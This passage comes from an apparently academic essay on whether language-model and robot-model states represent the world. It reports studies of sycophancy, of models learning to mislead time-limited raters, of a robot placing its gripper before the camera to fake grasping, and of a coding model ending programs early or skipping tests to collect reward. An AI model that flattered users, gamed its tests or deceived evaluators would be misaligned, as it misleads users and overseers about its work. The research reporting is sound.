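Developers can also select for accuracy by tuning 20 versions of a model, checking each one's answers against official records, and releasing only the most accurate version. The records, not the raters' opinions, then explain why that version was released. But this selects among whole models, so it is harder to say which internal states it gives a function to. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, gives the makers an even larger role. He treats language models like the models scientists use and concludes that they represent a class of appropriate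 text that their makers construct. That may be right about what a model represents for its users, but it doesn't settle whether the model's states have underived content.

### What ratings reward in practice

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers with his hoof, and his owner rewarded him when he was right. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners made a small involuntary movement when the taps reached the number they expected. Years of rewards for correct answers had taught Hans to stop at that movement, so his answers depended on what the questioner believed.

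Researchers can test a chatbot in a similar way, with a prompt in which the user states a mistaken belief. The tendency to go along with the user is called sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) found it in all five assistants tested. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

They also examined about 15,000 comparisons in which people who had chatted with a model chose between its responses. People tended to choose responses that matched their own views, and this was one of the best predictors of their choices. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen. Mistakes in such ratings therefore partly follow a pattern that a network can detect from the prompt. However, the models showed some sycophancy before they were tuned by reinforcement learning, so ratings can't be its only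 source.

Tuning can also make the raters less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage or written a correct computer program. After tuning, the models convinced people more often but didn't get more answers right. People's rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent for the reading questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

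This is unsurprising given the loss. Suppose a network can give two wrong answers to a question, one with an obvious flaw and one with a flaw that takes an hour to find. Raters with ten minutes will reject the first and often accept the second. Tuning then makes the second more probable, so raters accept a larger share of the wrong answers. The figure of 900 correct judgements in 1,000 may therefore change as tuning continues.

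The problem persisted in later systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. The 1,604 participants in their experiments rated the sycophantic responses as better.

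Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, expect human feedback to become less reliable as systems become more capable. They propose modelling what an evaluator believes about a system's behaviour to interpret her feedback better. For instance, if a rater approved of a program because she thought it passed its tests, developers could infer that she wanted a program that passes its tests, and could reward passing the tests instead of her approval. In terms of the example, this would move some of the reward from the 1,000 beliefs to the 900 facts.

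All of this evidence is about behaviour, so it doesn't directly show what any internal state represents. When a chatbot agrees that Sydney is Australia's capital, it may still have a state that tracks the facts but influences the answer less than a state that tracks the user's opinion. But the evidence counts against the simplest version of the argument from post-training, in which ratings select for accuracy itself. Ratings select for approval, which depends on accuracy as far as raters can recognise it. When nearly every rater can answer a question, there are few shared mistakes to learn, and the case for content about the world is fairly good. The case is much weaker when raters share a misconception or have no time to check.

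*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* adds that, at least in the case of understanding, a system can have a competence relevant to the world without having states directed at the world. A pupil who answers every question with what she thinks the examiner believes can pass a geography exam, and her answers will be useful to a traveller. So a chatbot's usefulness doesn't show whether its states are about places or about what people believe about those places.

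### Whether so small a stage can matter

Grindrod has a different objection, which would apply even if raters never made mistakes. He thinks it would be odd if a "relatively marginal procedure" made the difference between having content and lacking it. People ask whether a language model's states mean anything because the model performs impressively, and he attributes that performance mainly to pre-training. GPT-3 was already visibly capable as a chatbot before it was fine-tuned. When OpenAI introduced it in 2020, it also outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks.

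In a post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that fine-tuning has become more and more central to what language models can do. This weakens the claim that fine-tuning is marginal, but the oddity that worries Grindrod would remain even if fine-tuning accounted for half of a model's abilities.

A better reply is that, on their account, a state's function depends on what it was selected for, not on how much the selection improved performance. A sniffer dog spends a year or more learning about the world in general, then perhaps a few months learning to sit when it smells explosives. The later training barely improves its sense of smell, but it is why sitting now signals explosives. A short final stage of training can therefore give something a function. The example doesn't fully answer Grindrod, though, because the dog's brain presumably had states that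 represented smells before the explosives training began, and he thinks a network with only pre-training has no comparable states.

The argument from post-training has an odd consequence for direct preference optimisation, which trains a network alongside a frozen copy of it. After a few updates, the two networks still have nearly the same weights. If someone asks both for the capital of Australia, almost identical activations may produce almost identical answers. Yet on this argument, the activation in one network may be about Australia's capital while its counterpart in the other is not. Any account that bases content on history allows such pairs, so the problem isn't specific to chatbots. But on such an account, nobody could tell which of the two networks has content by examining them as they are now.

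Tuning may also give functions to only some of the network's states. If none of the comparisons mentions Kazakhstan, the state behind the network's answer about Kazakhstan's capital has never helped to earn a reward. A defender can say that tuning selected a general way of answering, which relies on whichever states track the facts, and that the state about Kazakhstan gets its function from this. On Millikan's similar account of camouflage, a skin pattern can have the function of hiding an animal even if no animal has displayed it before. This defense would work if the network has such a general mechanism. If tuning only adjusted its answers topic by topic, states about topics that raters never saw would have gained no function from it.

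### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu accepts that tuning involves genuine selection and that raters bring worldly norms into it, but he objects that the connection with the world belongs to the raters. When a frog strikes at a fly, the animal whose states supposedly have content is also the one that eats or goes hungry. In tuning, the network changes, but the rater is the one who has dealt with the things the answer is about. She compares the answer with what she believes, and the network receives only her verdict.

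He illustrates this with settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their language soon changes. "Outside" comes to mean a place where nobody can breathe, "heavy" and "light" shift in meaning because gravity is weaker, and "storm" refers to dust instead of rain. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. He says the model's states vary with text about a world, not with the world itself, and compares it to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

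But a map of Earth is still about Earth when it is on Mars. The map would mislead a walker there, and the settlers' model gives terrible advice, but neither failure shows a lack of content. The example shows that the model gets no live corrective feedback from Mars. The settlers could supply some themselves. Cojocariu says that the model's associations would shift only when new text from the settlers entered its training, but the settlers' ratings would shift them too. If the settlers rejected every answer that recommended fresh air, preference tuning would make such answers less probable.

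Borrowed connections are also common among people. A child learns that Neptune is a planet from a teacher who may never have seen it through a telescope, and the teacher corrects the child's mistakes. Cojocariu would answer that the child has already had direct contact with many other things, and that language builds on this contact. On his view, the contact comes before content, and representational accounts leave it out. This is a real difference between the child and the network, but it supports a requirement that a system have some contact of its own, which teleosemantic accounts would need a further reason to adopt.

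*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises the related objection that nothing guarantees that a model keeps a representational connection with the world, because people can freely alter the training text, the ratings and the prompts. This is true, but representation doesn't seem to require such a guarantee. The website Lucy read could have contained anything about Peano, and she still had a false belief about him. If raters conspired to reward "Sydney", the tuned network would learn to output "Sydney", and we would again have to ask whether it was wrong about Australia or right about the raters.

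In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, a reader, Wojciech Kryszak, raises the worry that a human judges the chatbot's success. He asks how this differs from engineers adjusting an industrial controller until it behaves as they want. Human judgement doesn't seem to be a problem in itself. A breeder who keeps only the dogs that find the most birds also judges their success, yet it is natural to say that the dogs' sense of smell gives them information about birds. Raters don't assign meanings to a network's activations, just as the breeder doesn't assign meanings to states of a dog's brain.

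How the breeder judges the dogs does matter. If he counts the birds that fly up, the birds determine which dogs he keeps. If he keeps the dogs that point to where he thinks the birds are, he may end up with dogs that watch his face, as Hans watched his questioners. Most chatbot raters fall between these cases because they can look up some answers, such as a capital city, but not all of them. The same is true of the settlers on Mars. Their ratings can teach the model what they have found out about the planet, but if they all share a mistaken belief about it, the ratings will reward the model for repeating it.

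## Robots and coding models trained on results

Shared mistakes have less effect on a robot that has to lift a cup than on a chatbot tuned on ratings, because the cup stays on the table whenever the gripper misses it. Coding models are similar, since a program either returns the right values when run or doesn't. So training on results might seem to give a network's states content about the world more reliably than training on ratings does.

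But a network that receives pictures or controls an arm doesn't necessarily learn from results. That depends on which signal changes which weights.

### Pictures and their captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a caption. During training they receive a batch of $N$ images with their captions, and the training program compares every image with every caption. The loss for image $i$ is

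$$-\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the vectors of image $i$ and caption $j$, and $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how much differences in similarity matter. Each caption has a corresponding loss. Training changes the weights of both networks so that matching pairs become more similar and other pairs less.

Suppose a batch has four images, each with its own caption. For a photograph of a horse in a field, $s/\tau$ is 3 for the right caption and 1 for each of the others. The right caption then has a probability of 0.71, and the loss is 0.34. If the other captions describe a kitchen, a ship and a bridge, the networks could lower this loss by responding to the grass and ignoring the horse. CLIP's batches contained tens of thousands of pairs, so grass alone would rarely have been enough to identify the right caption.

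Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that CLIP's states carry information about the world, since people photographed real scenes and described them. But they doubt that training gave the states the function of carrying that information, because success in training meant only matching images with the right captions. So on their view, images are not sufficient for content, and they are not necessary either, since a chatbot trained only on text can acquire the right functions through preference tuning.

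Their doubt about CLIP is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello-GPT. That model was also trained only to predict, and they argued that tracking the board was the most efficient way to predict moves. Tracking horses is surely an efficient way to match thousands of photographs of horses with differently worded captions. They could reply that a list of moves determines the whole board, while a caption describes little of a photograph. That is a difference of degree, so CLIP seems more like a weaker case than a different kind of case.

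### A language model that chooses a robot's next step

SayCan, a system that Google researchers presented in 2022, connects a language model to a robot. When someone spills a drink and asks for help, the language model estimates how likely each of the robot's skills is to be a useful next step, based on a written description of the skill. A separate component estimates how likely the robot is to succeed at each skill from where it is. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product of the two estimates.

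Suppose the language model gives 0.5 to "pick up the vacuum cleaner" and 0.3 to "pick up the sponge". The other component gives the first skill 0.02, because there is no vacuum cleaner in the room, and the second 0.8. The products are 0.01 and 0.24, so the robot chooses to pick up the sponge.

The engineers trained the second component on whether earlier attempts succeeded, but they never trained the language model on the robot's results. If the robot dropped the sponge a hundred times, the language model would still assign the same probabilities to the same descriptions. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the robot's body adds nothing to the content of the language model's states, though the model keeps whatever content it already had.

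So a body isn't sufficient for content either, and text-trained chatbots again suggest that it isn't necessary. This follows from the requirement of selection, since a camera or an arm matters to content only if it affects which internal states training preserves.

In a later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such combined systems belongs to the language model, a planning module or the whole arrangement over time. In SayCan, for example, the second component's estimate of 0.8 may well be about whether the robot can pick up the sponge, because engineers trained that component on successes and failures. The whole system would then have a state about the sponge, even though the language model's activations for "sponge" had gained no content from the robot.

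### Copying a demonstrator

A vision-language-action model, such as RT-2 or OpenVLA, takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. Engineers usually start with a network pre-trained on text and images, then fine-tune it on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. Fine-tuning changes weights that also process language, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think it plausibly gives the network's states new functions. On their account, it selects states that carry information about the robot's surroundings because those states improve performance on physical tasks.

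Imitation training, however, scores a robot's movements by how closely they match a demonstrator's, not by whether they succeed. RT-2 and the original OpenVLA turn movements into tokens and predict them much as language models predict words. The loss in a later version of OpenVLA is the absolute difference between the movement the network proposes and the one the demonstrator made. If the demonstrator moved the gripper 30 centimetres to the handle of a mug, proposals of 29 and 31 centimetres have the same loss, even if the gripper would grasp the handle at 29 and knock the mug over at 31. Grasping the mug by its rim might also work but have a larger loss than either.

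No robot needs to move while a network trains on demonstrations, so the network's own failures can't affect its weights. These failures can also compound, because a small deviation takes the robot to a position that no demonstrator was in, where its next movement is likely to be less accurate.

A weaker form of the claim still holds. The demonstrator moved the gripper 30 centimetres because the mug was there, so a state that tracks the mug's position helps the network match her movement. A state that tracks where she was going to reach would also help. The two positions differ when she misses, for example because of glare on the table. If engineers discard the recordings in which she missed, copying such mistakes doesn't improve the network's training score, whereas copying raters' mistakes can improve a chatbot's. But only the discarded recordings could have favoured one state over the other,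 so this training history doesn't determine which one the network has.

Matching demonstrations more closely can make a robot more successful. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a revised training recipe that included the loss based on absolute differences raised OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, from 76.5 to 97.1 per cent. But the network improved by learning to match movements better, and success or failure in the simulator was used only to evaluate it afterwards.

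In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that the training of recent robot models, including those of the company Physical Intelligence, "couples perception, action, and success". This description overstates the role of success in a model trained only on demonstrations, but it fits one of the company's newer models much better.

### Espresso and a shirt collar

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model that also learns from its own attempts. After training on demonstrations, it improves in rounds:

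1. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, called the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain before success.
3. The training program uses these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected.
4. The robot's model trains on the recorded actions, with the marks as an extra input. When the robot later works on the task, it receives the mark for a good action every time.

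The reward is −1 for each step before the last. The last step adds 0 after a success and a large negative number after a failure. Let $V$ be the reward that the value function predicts for the rest of the attempt. For a stretch of $N$ steps beginning at time $t$, the program computes the advantage

$$A = (r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1}) + V_{t+N} - V_t.$$

Suppose the robot is making espresso and the value function predicts 100 more steps, so $V$ is −100. If the prediction falls to 80 after ten steps, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the original prediction. If the robot instead drops the coffee holder during those ten steps and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −10 − 130 + 100 = −40, because the robot is 40 steps behind. A dropped holder can therefore change the weights of both networks.

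The tasks were to make a double espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes for a factory. On espresso and the most varied laundry, the final model had more than twice as many successes per hour as a version trained on demonstrations of the same tasks, and it failed about half as often. Its success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except the most varied laundry. In one run it made espresso for 13 hours.

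In one experiment, researchers laid out a T-shirt so that the model trained on demonstrations often folded it with the collar facing down, and they counted an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without corrections or new demonstrations, the model succeeded 97 per cent of the time. If it already had a state that depended on which way the collar faced, this training probably gave that state more control over the folding. Dretske's rat learned in much the same way when food connected the light to pressing the bar.

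Other groups have trained models on results from many robots at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, such as brewing tea and restocking shelves. The only reward was 1 for a successful attempt, and a single model reached an average success rate of 95 per cent.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method, used with up to 96 robots, that contrasts less sharply with imitation. When an attempt fails, the program searches for similar moments in successful attempts and trains the network more often on what the robots did in those moments. It never trains the network to copy the failed actions. With 96 robots, the success rate for packaging phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent.

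This network is still imitating, but it copies movements that worked when robots made them. On Millikan's account, such copying can pass on a function. So how training changes the weights seems to matter less for content than whether results determine what the network keeps doing.

| System | What the training signal depends on | Weights that change | Effect of the robot's own failure |
|---|---|---|---|
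| CLIP | Which caption belongs to which image | Both networks | None, as there is no robot |
| SayCan's language model | Only its earlier training on text | None once the robot is attached | None |
| Model that imitates people | Difference from a demonstrator's movement | Those of the model that moves the robot | None |
| π\*0.6 in later rounds | Labelled outcome, time taken and operators' corrections | Those of the robot's model and the value function | Changes both in the next round |

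### Who decides that the shirt is folded

Someone has to label the outcomes of real attempts. Amin and colleagues asked raters to judge each attempt by several measures of quality, then combined the judgements into a label. The operators of the 96 robots also labelled each attempt. So the feedback these networks get is often someone's opinion of the result, as in preference tuning.

The robot's raters are in a better position than a chatbot's, though, because they look at what the robot did. A rater who isn't sure which way the shirt's collar is facing can look again instead of relying on memory, as a chatbot's rater may have to when judging a claim about Australia. Raters are also unlikely to share a misconception about a particular collar, and a clock can show whether the robot finished within the 200 seconds allowed.

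Labelling takes a lot of work, so some researchers use a trained model to judge the robot. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewards from such a model raised success rates on four tasks from about 30 to about 90 per cent within 200 attempts. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes robots whose only reward comes from a model that watches video of them. The researchers measured success separately, for instance by checking whether a drawer had closed to within a certain tolerance, and gave these measurements to neither the robot nor the judging model. If the judging model classifies an open drawer as closed, training strengthens whatever the robot did to produce that error.

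A robot has also learned to exploit such a gap when humans judged its behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. If a state's content depends on what made the resulting behaviour succeed in training, the state behind this movement was about how things looked from that camera. Judges who also saw footage from the side would have rated the movement a failure.

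### Sixteen answers to one problem

Language models can also train on results that a program checks. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe giving a pre-trained model mathematics and programming problems without worked solutions. The model wrote several answers to each problem. A program checked its final mathematics answers against known ones and ran its code on prepared test cases. The model received one reward for correctness and another, weighted equally, for putting the answer in the required format.

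Leaving the format aside, suppose the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The strength of the change for answer $i$ depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer scores about 1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the correct answers, including the reasoning that led to them, more probable and the tokens of the others less probable. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every score is zero and the problem has no effect on training.

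The model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The researchers chose not to use a trained network to judge answers to these problems, because the model might learn to exploit it.

Training on checked answers still reinforces any method that produces the right answer. Suppose a model has to reduce 16/64 to its lowest terms. Dividing the top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4, but so does crossing out the two sixes, so training on this problem would reinforce both methods equally. Crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, which is wrong, so training that included this problem would penalise the trick. Whether training selects for a sound method therefore depends on which problems the engineers include.

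### The task or the test

The difficulty is clearer in programming. Suppose a model is asked to write a program that sorts lists of numbers, and the tests use three particular lists. A program that recognises those three lists and prints stored answers passes every test but cannot sort any other list. If training rewards the model for writing such programs, it is unclear whether the model's states are about sorting or about the tests.

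*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model that discovered shortcuts while training on programming tasks. One shortcut ended a program before all the tests had run, which the training system counted as a pass. Another skipped tests. In both cases, the model received the reward without completing the task.

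A frog that swallows a lead pellet gets no meal, but a coding model gets full reward for a program that exits before the tests run. The model's past behaviour therefore succeeded because its programs were marked as passing. A faulty test can also reject a correct program, and training then makes that program less likely. In both cases, training adjusts the model's weights to fit the test result, even though the result is wrong about whether the program does the task.

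Williams uses a model's training history to decide which task it is performing. He notes that in pre-training, probable words tend to be appropriate, but only their probability drives the changes to the weights. By the same reasoning, programs that pass their tests tend to be correct, but only passing drives the changes. Yet Williams also thinks human ratings can give a model the task of answering appropriately, even though the ratings are what drive the changes in that case. He could say that raters are trying to reward appropriate answers, and people who write tests are presumably trying to reward correct programs too. But if the content of a model's states depended on what those people had in mind, it would be derived content, like the fuel gauge's.

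A network has many states, so it may also be too simple to ask whether the network represents the task or the tests. A model that takes a shortcut only when a problem is hard must be sensitive both to what the problem requires and to what will pass the tests. The model that Baker and colleagues studied sometimes wrote in its reasoning, before producing a program, that its plan was a hack. One state could therefore be about the task while another is about the tests and has more influence on the final program. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that training may select for contents that don't match any human concept. A state might track some mixture of correct programs and incorrect ones that happen to pass, for which we have no word.

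We can distinguish a claim's content from how the claim depends on the world. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, calls an output "answerable" to the extent that a mismatch with the world can affect whether a system produces, accepts or withdraws it. He compares two reports that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead. One comes from a calibrated instrument with records and checks. The other comes from a language model that has no access to the sample and picks the number because it is typical of such reports. The reports have the same truth conditions, but only the first depends on the sample in a way that could expose an error.

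Training on results makes a network's states more answerable to the world. If a robot folds a shirt with the collar facing down, that can count as an error even if every demonstrator folded shirts that way. Similarly, a crash can count against a program even if many programmers would have approved the code. Results are a more direct standard of success than a rater's memory or a written record. But they don't by themselves determine what the states represent, because several descriptions may fit the same successes.

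Engineers can rule out some of these descriptions by adding tests. If they keep changing the lists, stored answers stop working, and a state that tracks whether a list is in order becomes more useful than one that tracks three familiar lists. But if no test list ever contains a negative number, a program that sorts only positive numbers does as well on the tests as one that sorts all numbers. The training would then not settle whether the model's states are about ordering numbers or only about ordering positive ones.

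## A finished model that looks for its own mistakes

Once training has ended, a failed test no longer changes a coding model's weights, so the model learns nothing lasting from it. But if developers connect the model to a tool that runs programs, it can read the test's result and revise the code it wrote. That looks like the error detection some philosophers require for representational content.

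### A function that fails on four numbers

Suppose a user asks a coding agent (a language model connected to tools) to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle number when the list is sorted, or the average of the two middle numbers if the list has an even length.

1. The model writes a function that sorts the list and returns the item halfway along.
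2. The agent's software runs two tests that the user supplied. For 3, 1, 2 the function correctly returns 2. For 4, 1, 3, 2 it returns 3, but the right answer is 2.5.
3. The software adds a message to the model's input, which gives the expected value and the returned one.
4. The model writes that the function mishandles lists of even length and adds a rule for them. Both tests now pass.

The test program detects that 3 differs from 2.5, but the model identifies the mistake that caused the difference, so detecting the mistake depends on both.

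The repair changes the text of the function but not the activations that produced the faulty line. In a standard language model, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a later message can't affect them. The model computes new activations for the new text.

The repair lasts as long as the failure message or the corrected function stays in the model's input. If the user starts a new conversation and asks for the same function, the model may make the same mistake, because its weights haven't changed. The woman who found the bakery shut, by contrast, will probably remember its closing time next week.

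### Rereading without a test

Without the tests, the model would have to find the mistake by rereading its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4 got 95.5 per cent of school maths problems right at first, 91.5 per cent after one review and 89.0 per cent after two. When the researchers used the known answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, its score rose to 97.5 per cent.

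That improvement doesn't show that the model was good at finding its errors, because they were identified using the known answers. On multiple-choice questions with five options, the same help raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. Guessing at random among the untried options would correct half of the wrong answers within two attempts, raising the score to 87.9 per cent.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argued that models can correct themselves unaided if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero, so that they always produce the most probable token. But Huang and colleagues had also tested GPT-4-Turbo at zero temperature, with a prompt that presented its answer as possibly right or wrong. Its maths score still fell from 91.5 to 88.0 per cent after one review, though that is only 7 questions in 200.

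Later studies separately count the wrong answers that a review corrects and the right answers that it makes wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Reviewing their own answers lowered the models' accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on school maths. The table shows two contrasting results.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no reading |
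|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 230 of 1,319 | 2,921 of 3,270 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 381 of 1,089 (35%) | 122 of 349 (35%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 44 of 230 (19%) | 159 of 2,921 (5%) |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models fixed 35 per cent of their wrong answers. The larger one still lost accuracy because it started with few wrong answers and many right ones, and it spoiled more answers than it fixed. So a fall in accuracy doesn't show that a model can't detect its errors. The larger model was much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but that could also happen without any error detection. If a model is less consistent on hard questions, answering every question afresh, without using its first attempt, will change a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

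### Other people's errors and its own

A model that leaves an error standing may be unable to correct it, or may have the ability and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, the text might give 1 + 1 as 3. Let $a$ be the share of cases in which a model reaches the right answer when the error is the user's, and $b$ the share when the error is in its own reply. Tsui calls

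$$1 - \frac{b}{a}$$

the model's blind spot. If a model recovers from 80 per cent of users' errors and 20 per cent of its own, the blind spot is 75 per cent.

Across 14 models without special reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3 per cent, although the word doesn't indicate what is wrong. These models could evidently correct many of the errors but usually didn't without it. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length, had a small blind spot or none.

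The models hadn't made the planted errors themselves, so these figures don't measure how often a model overlooks its own. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of these, which is a lower bound on the share they could have caught. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) attributes failed self-correction mainly to models' not noticing errors while they reason. But its four open models solved fewer than 40 per cent of problems even when given the error's location, so knowing where an error is may not be enough. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) is more encouraging, and reports that even models without reasoning training can recover from planted errors.

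Reasoning models often write "Wait" without prompting, but their answers rarely change as a result. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what eight reasoning models did after first reaching an answer to a maths problem. Over 90 per cent of their later checks left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. The checking raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that such checks fixed just five of DeepSeek-R1's failed answers, all by changing the format. Both results leave out mistakes that a model fixed before it first gave an answer, so they probably understate how much reasoning models correct themselves.

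Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, distinguished corrections that follow a visible contradiction or failed check from corrections that begin with a doubt about a step that looks fine. The second kind made up 22 to 35 per cent of reasoning models' successful corrections. On average, only 24.4 per cent of such doubts occurred when the solution had gone wrong. To tell whether the doubts track errors, we would also need to know how often solutions had gone wrong when the model expressed no doubt. If that was also about a quarter of the time, the doubts were no better than chance at identifying errors, though they could still be useful because they make the model check again.

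Most of these experiments used fairly small open models, so the percentages may be quite different for the strongest systems of 2026.

### A state that predicts the error

A model that doesn't correct an answer may still have an internal state that depends on whether the answer is wrong. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes on reasoning models' activations at points where the models had reached a possible answer. They measured how often a probe rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. Most probes scored above 0.7, and one scored above 0.9 on difficult competition problems. When the researchers used a probe to stop a model once it had probably found the right answer, the model used up to 24 per cent fewer tokens without losing accuracy, so it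 evidently hadn't been making full use of the information it had about whether its answers were right.

But a state can predict errors without being about them. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so a state that tracks difficulty will also predict mistakes. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that, early in the reasoning, activations add little to predictions based on the solution's length, the model's confidence and the question's difficulty. The activations could still help to distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which difficulty alone can't explain.

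Another possibility is that the state tracks whether the model is recalling something. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Obama has strong links with Chicago, so the model draws on stored associations with him, much as it does when it gives a true answer. In one model, detection scores were about 0.48 to 0.69 for errors of this kind and 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without such an association.

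Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated an answer's correctness from the model's own verdict on it. Four models answered questions and then judged whether their answers were right. Lu picked out the cases where a model judged wrongly, such as when it endorsed 197 as the answer to 14 × 14 or rejected a right answer. A probe that tracked the truth should have scored the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones. Lu's probes often did the reverse, even though Lu had read the activations before asking for the verdict. Even a probe built only from labels of right and wrong did this when Lu built it on maths questions and tested it on questions about films, or vice versa. So a state that seems to track the truth may mainly track what the model is about to endorse.

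This doesn't rule out error detection, since people can't compare their beliefs directly with the truth either and must rely on their own judgement, which is sometimes wrong. But if the same state leads a model both to write 197 and to judge it correct, asking the model to check its answer won't reveal the mistake, just as comparing two speed indicators won't reveal an error caused by their shared power supply. The test of the median function is better in this respect, because the computer running the function returns 3 regardless of what the model would have judged correct.

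### What the failed test falsifies

On Bickhard's account, an action shows an error when it ends in a different internal state from the one the system had indicated. The coding agent may meet this condition. When the model writes the test command, its activations may already favour a report that the tests pass. The failure message then puts the model into a different state, which affects what it writes next.

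It matters whether the model really expected the tests to pass. If it would have reacted to the failure message in the same way whatever it expected, the message worked like a new instruction and falsified nothing. Researchers could check this by altering the activations that encode the expectation, if there are any, and seeing whether the reaction changes. Even if it does, the failed test falsifies only the expectation that these tests would pass. That expectation depended on the function being right, the tests being right and the software running the correct file.

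Bickhard might not accept the agent as an example. He held that a trained network's classifications are not representations, because the network doesn't take them to correspond to anything in the world. The classifications only help to set up indications of what a system can do. But he was writing about networks that classify patterns, and a coding agent also chooses actions. A bigger obstacle is that he counted an action as successful if it helps to keep the system going. Passing a test doesn't help to keep the agent's computer running, so it would be a success for the user but not for the agent.

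An agent that simply rewrote its code whenever a test failed would be like the Watt governor, which reacts to a discrepancy but can't detect its own errors. Bielecka and Miłkowski also require independent sources that check each other.

Suppose a language model writes that an order costs 42 dollars and, three lines later, that it costs 48. To correct this, it has to treat both figures as the price of the same order, so it seems to meet their condition in a minimal way. But the two lines are hardly independent, because the same weights produced both and the first line was part of the input for the second. Kim and colleagues also found that failed solutions often drift away from the right answer while remaining coherent from step to step, which leaves no contradiction to spot. A test written by the model can have the same weakness. If the test gives 3 as the median of 4, 1, 3 and 2, instead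 of 2.5, the faulty function passes.

Buckner's theory is harder to apply, because it bases content on where learning from errors would lead, and a model with fixed weights no longer learns. A defender could appeal to what the model would learn if training resumed. But engineers could resume training with tests or with human ratings, and these might push the same state in different directions. The state's present content would then depend on which method the engineers chose, and they haven't chosen one.

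The defender could instead point to corrections within a conversation. After the failure message, the model averages the two middle numbers, which suggests that its earlier states were about medians and not just middle items. This is reasonable evidence, but the user's request for a median already supports the same interpretation. And because nothing carries over to the next conversation, the model doesn't show the gradual improvement that Buckner's theory relies on.

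### Unplugging the test server

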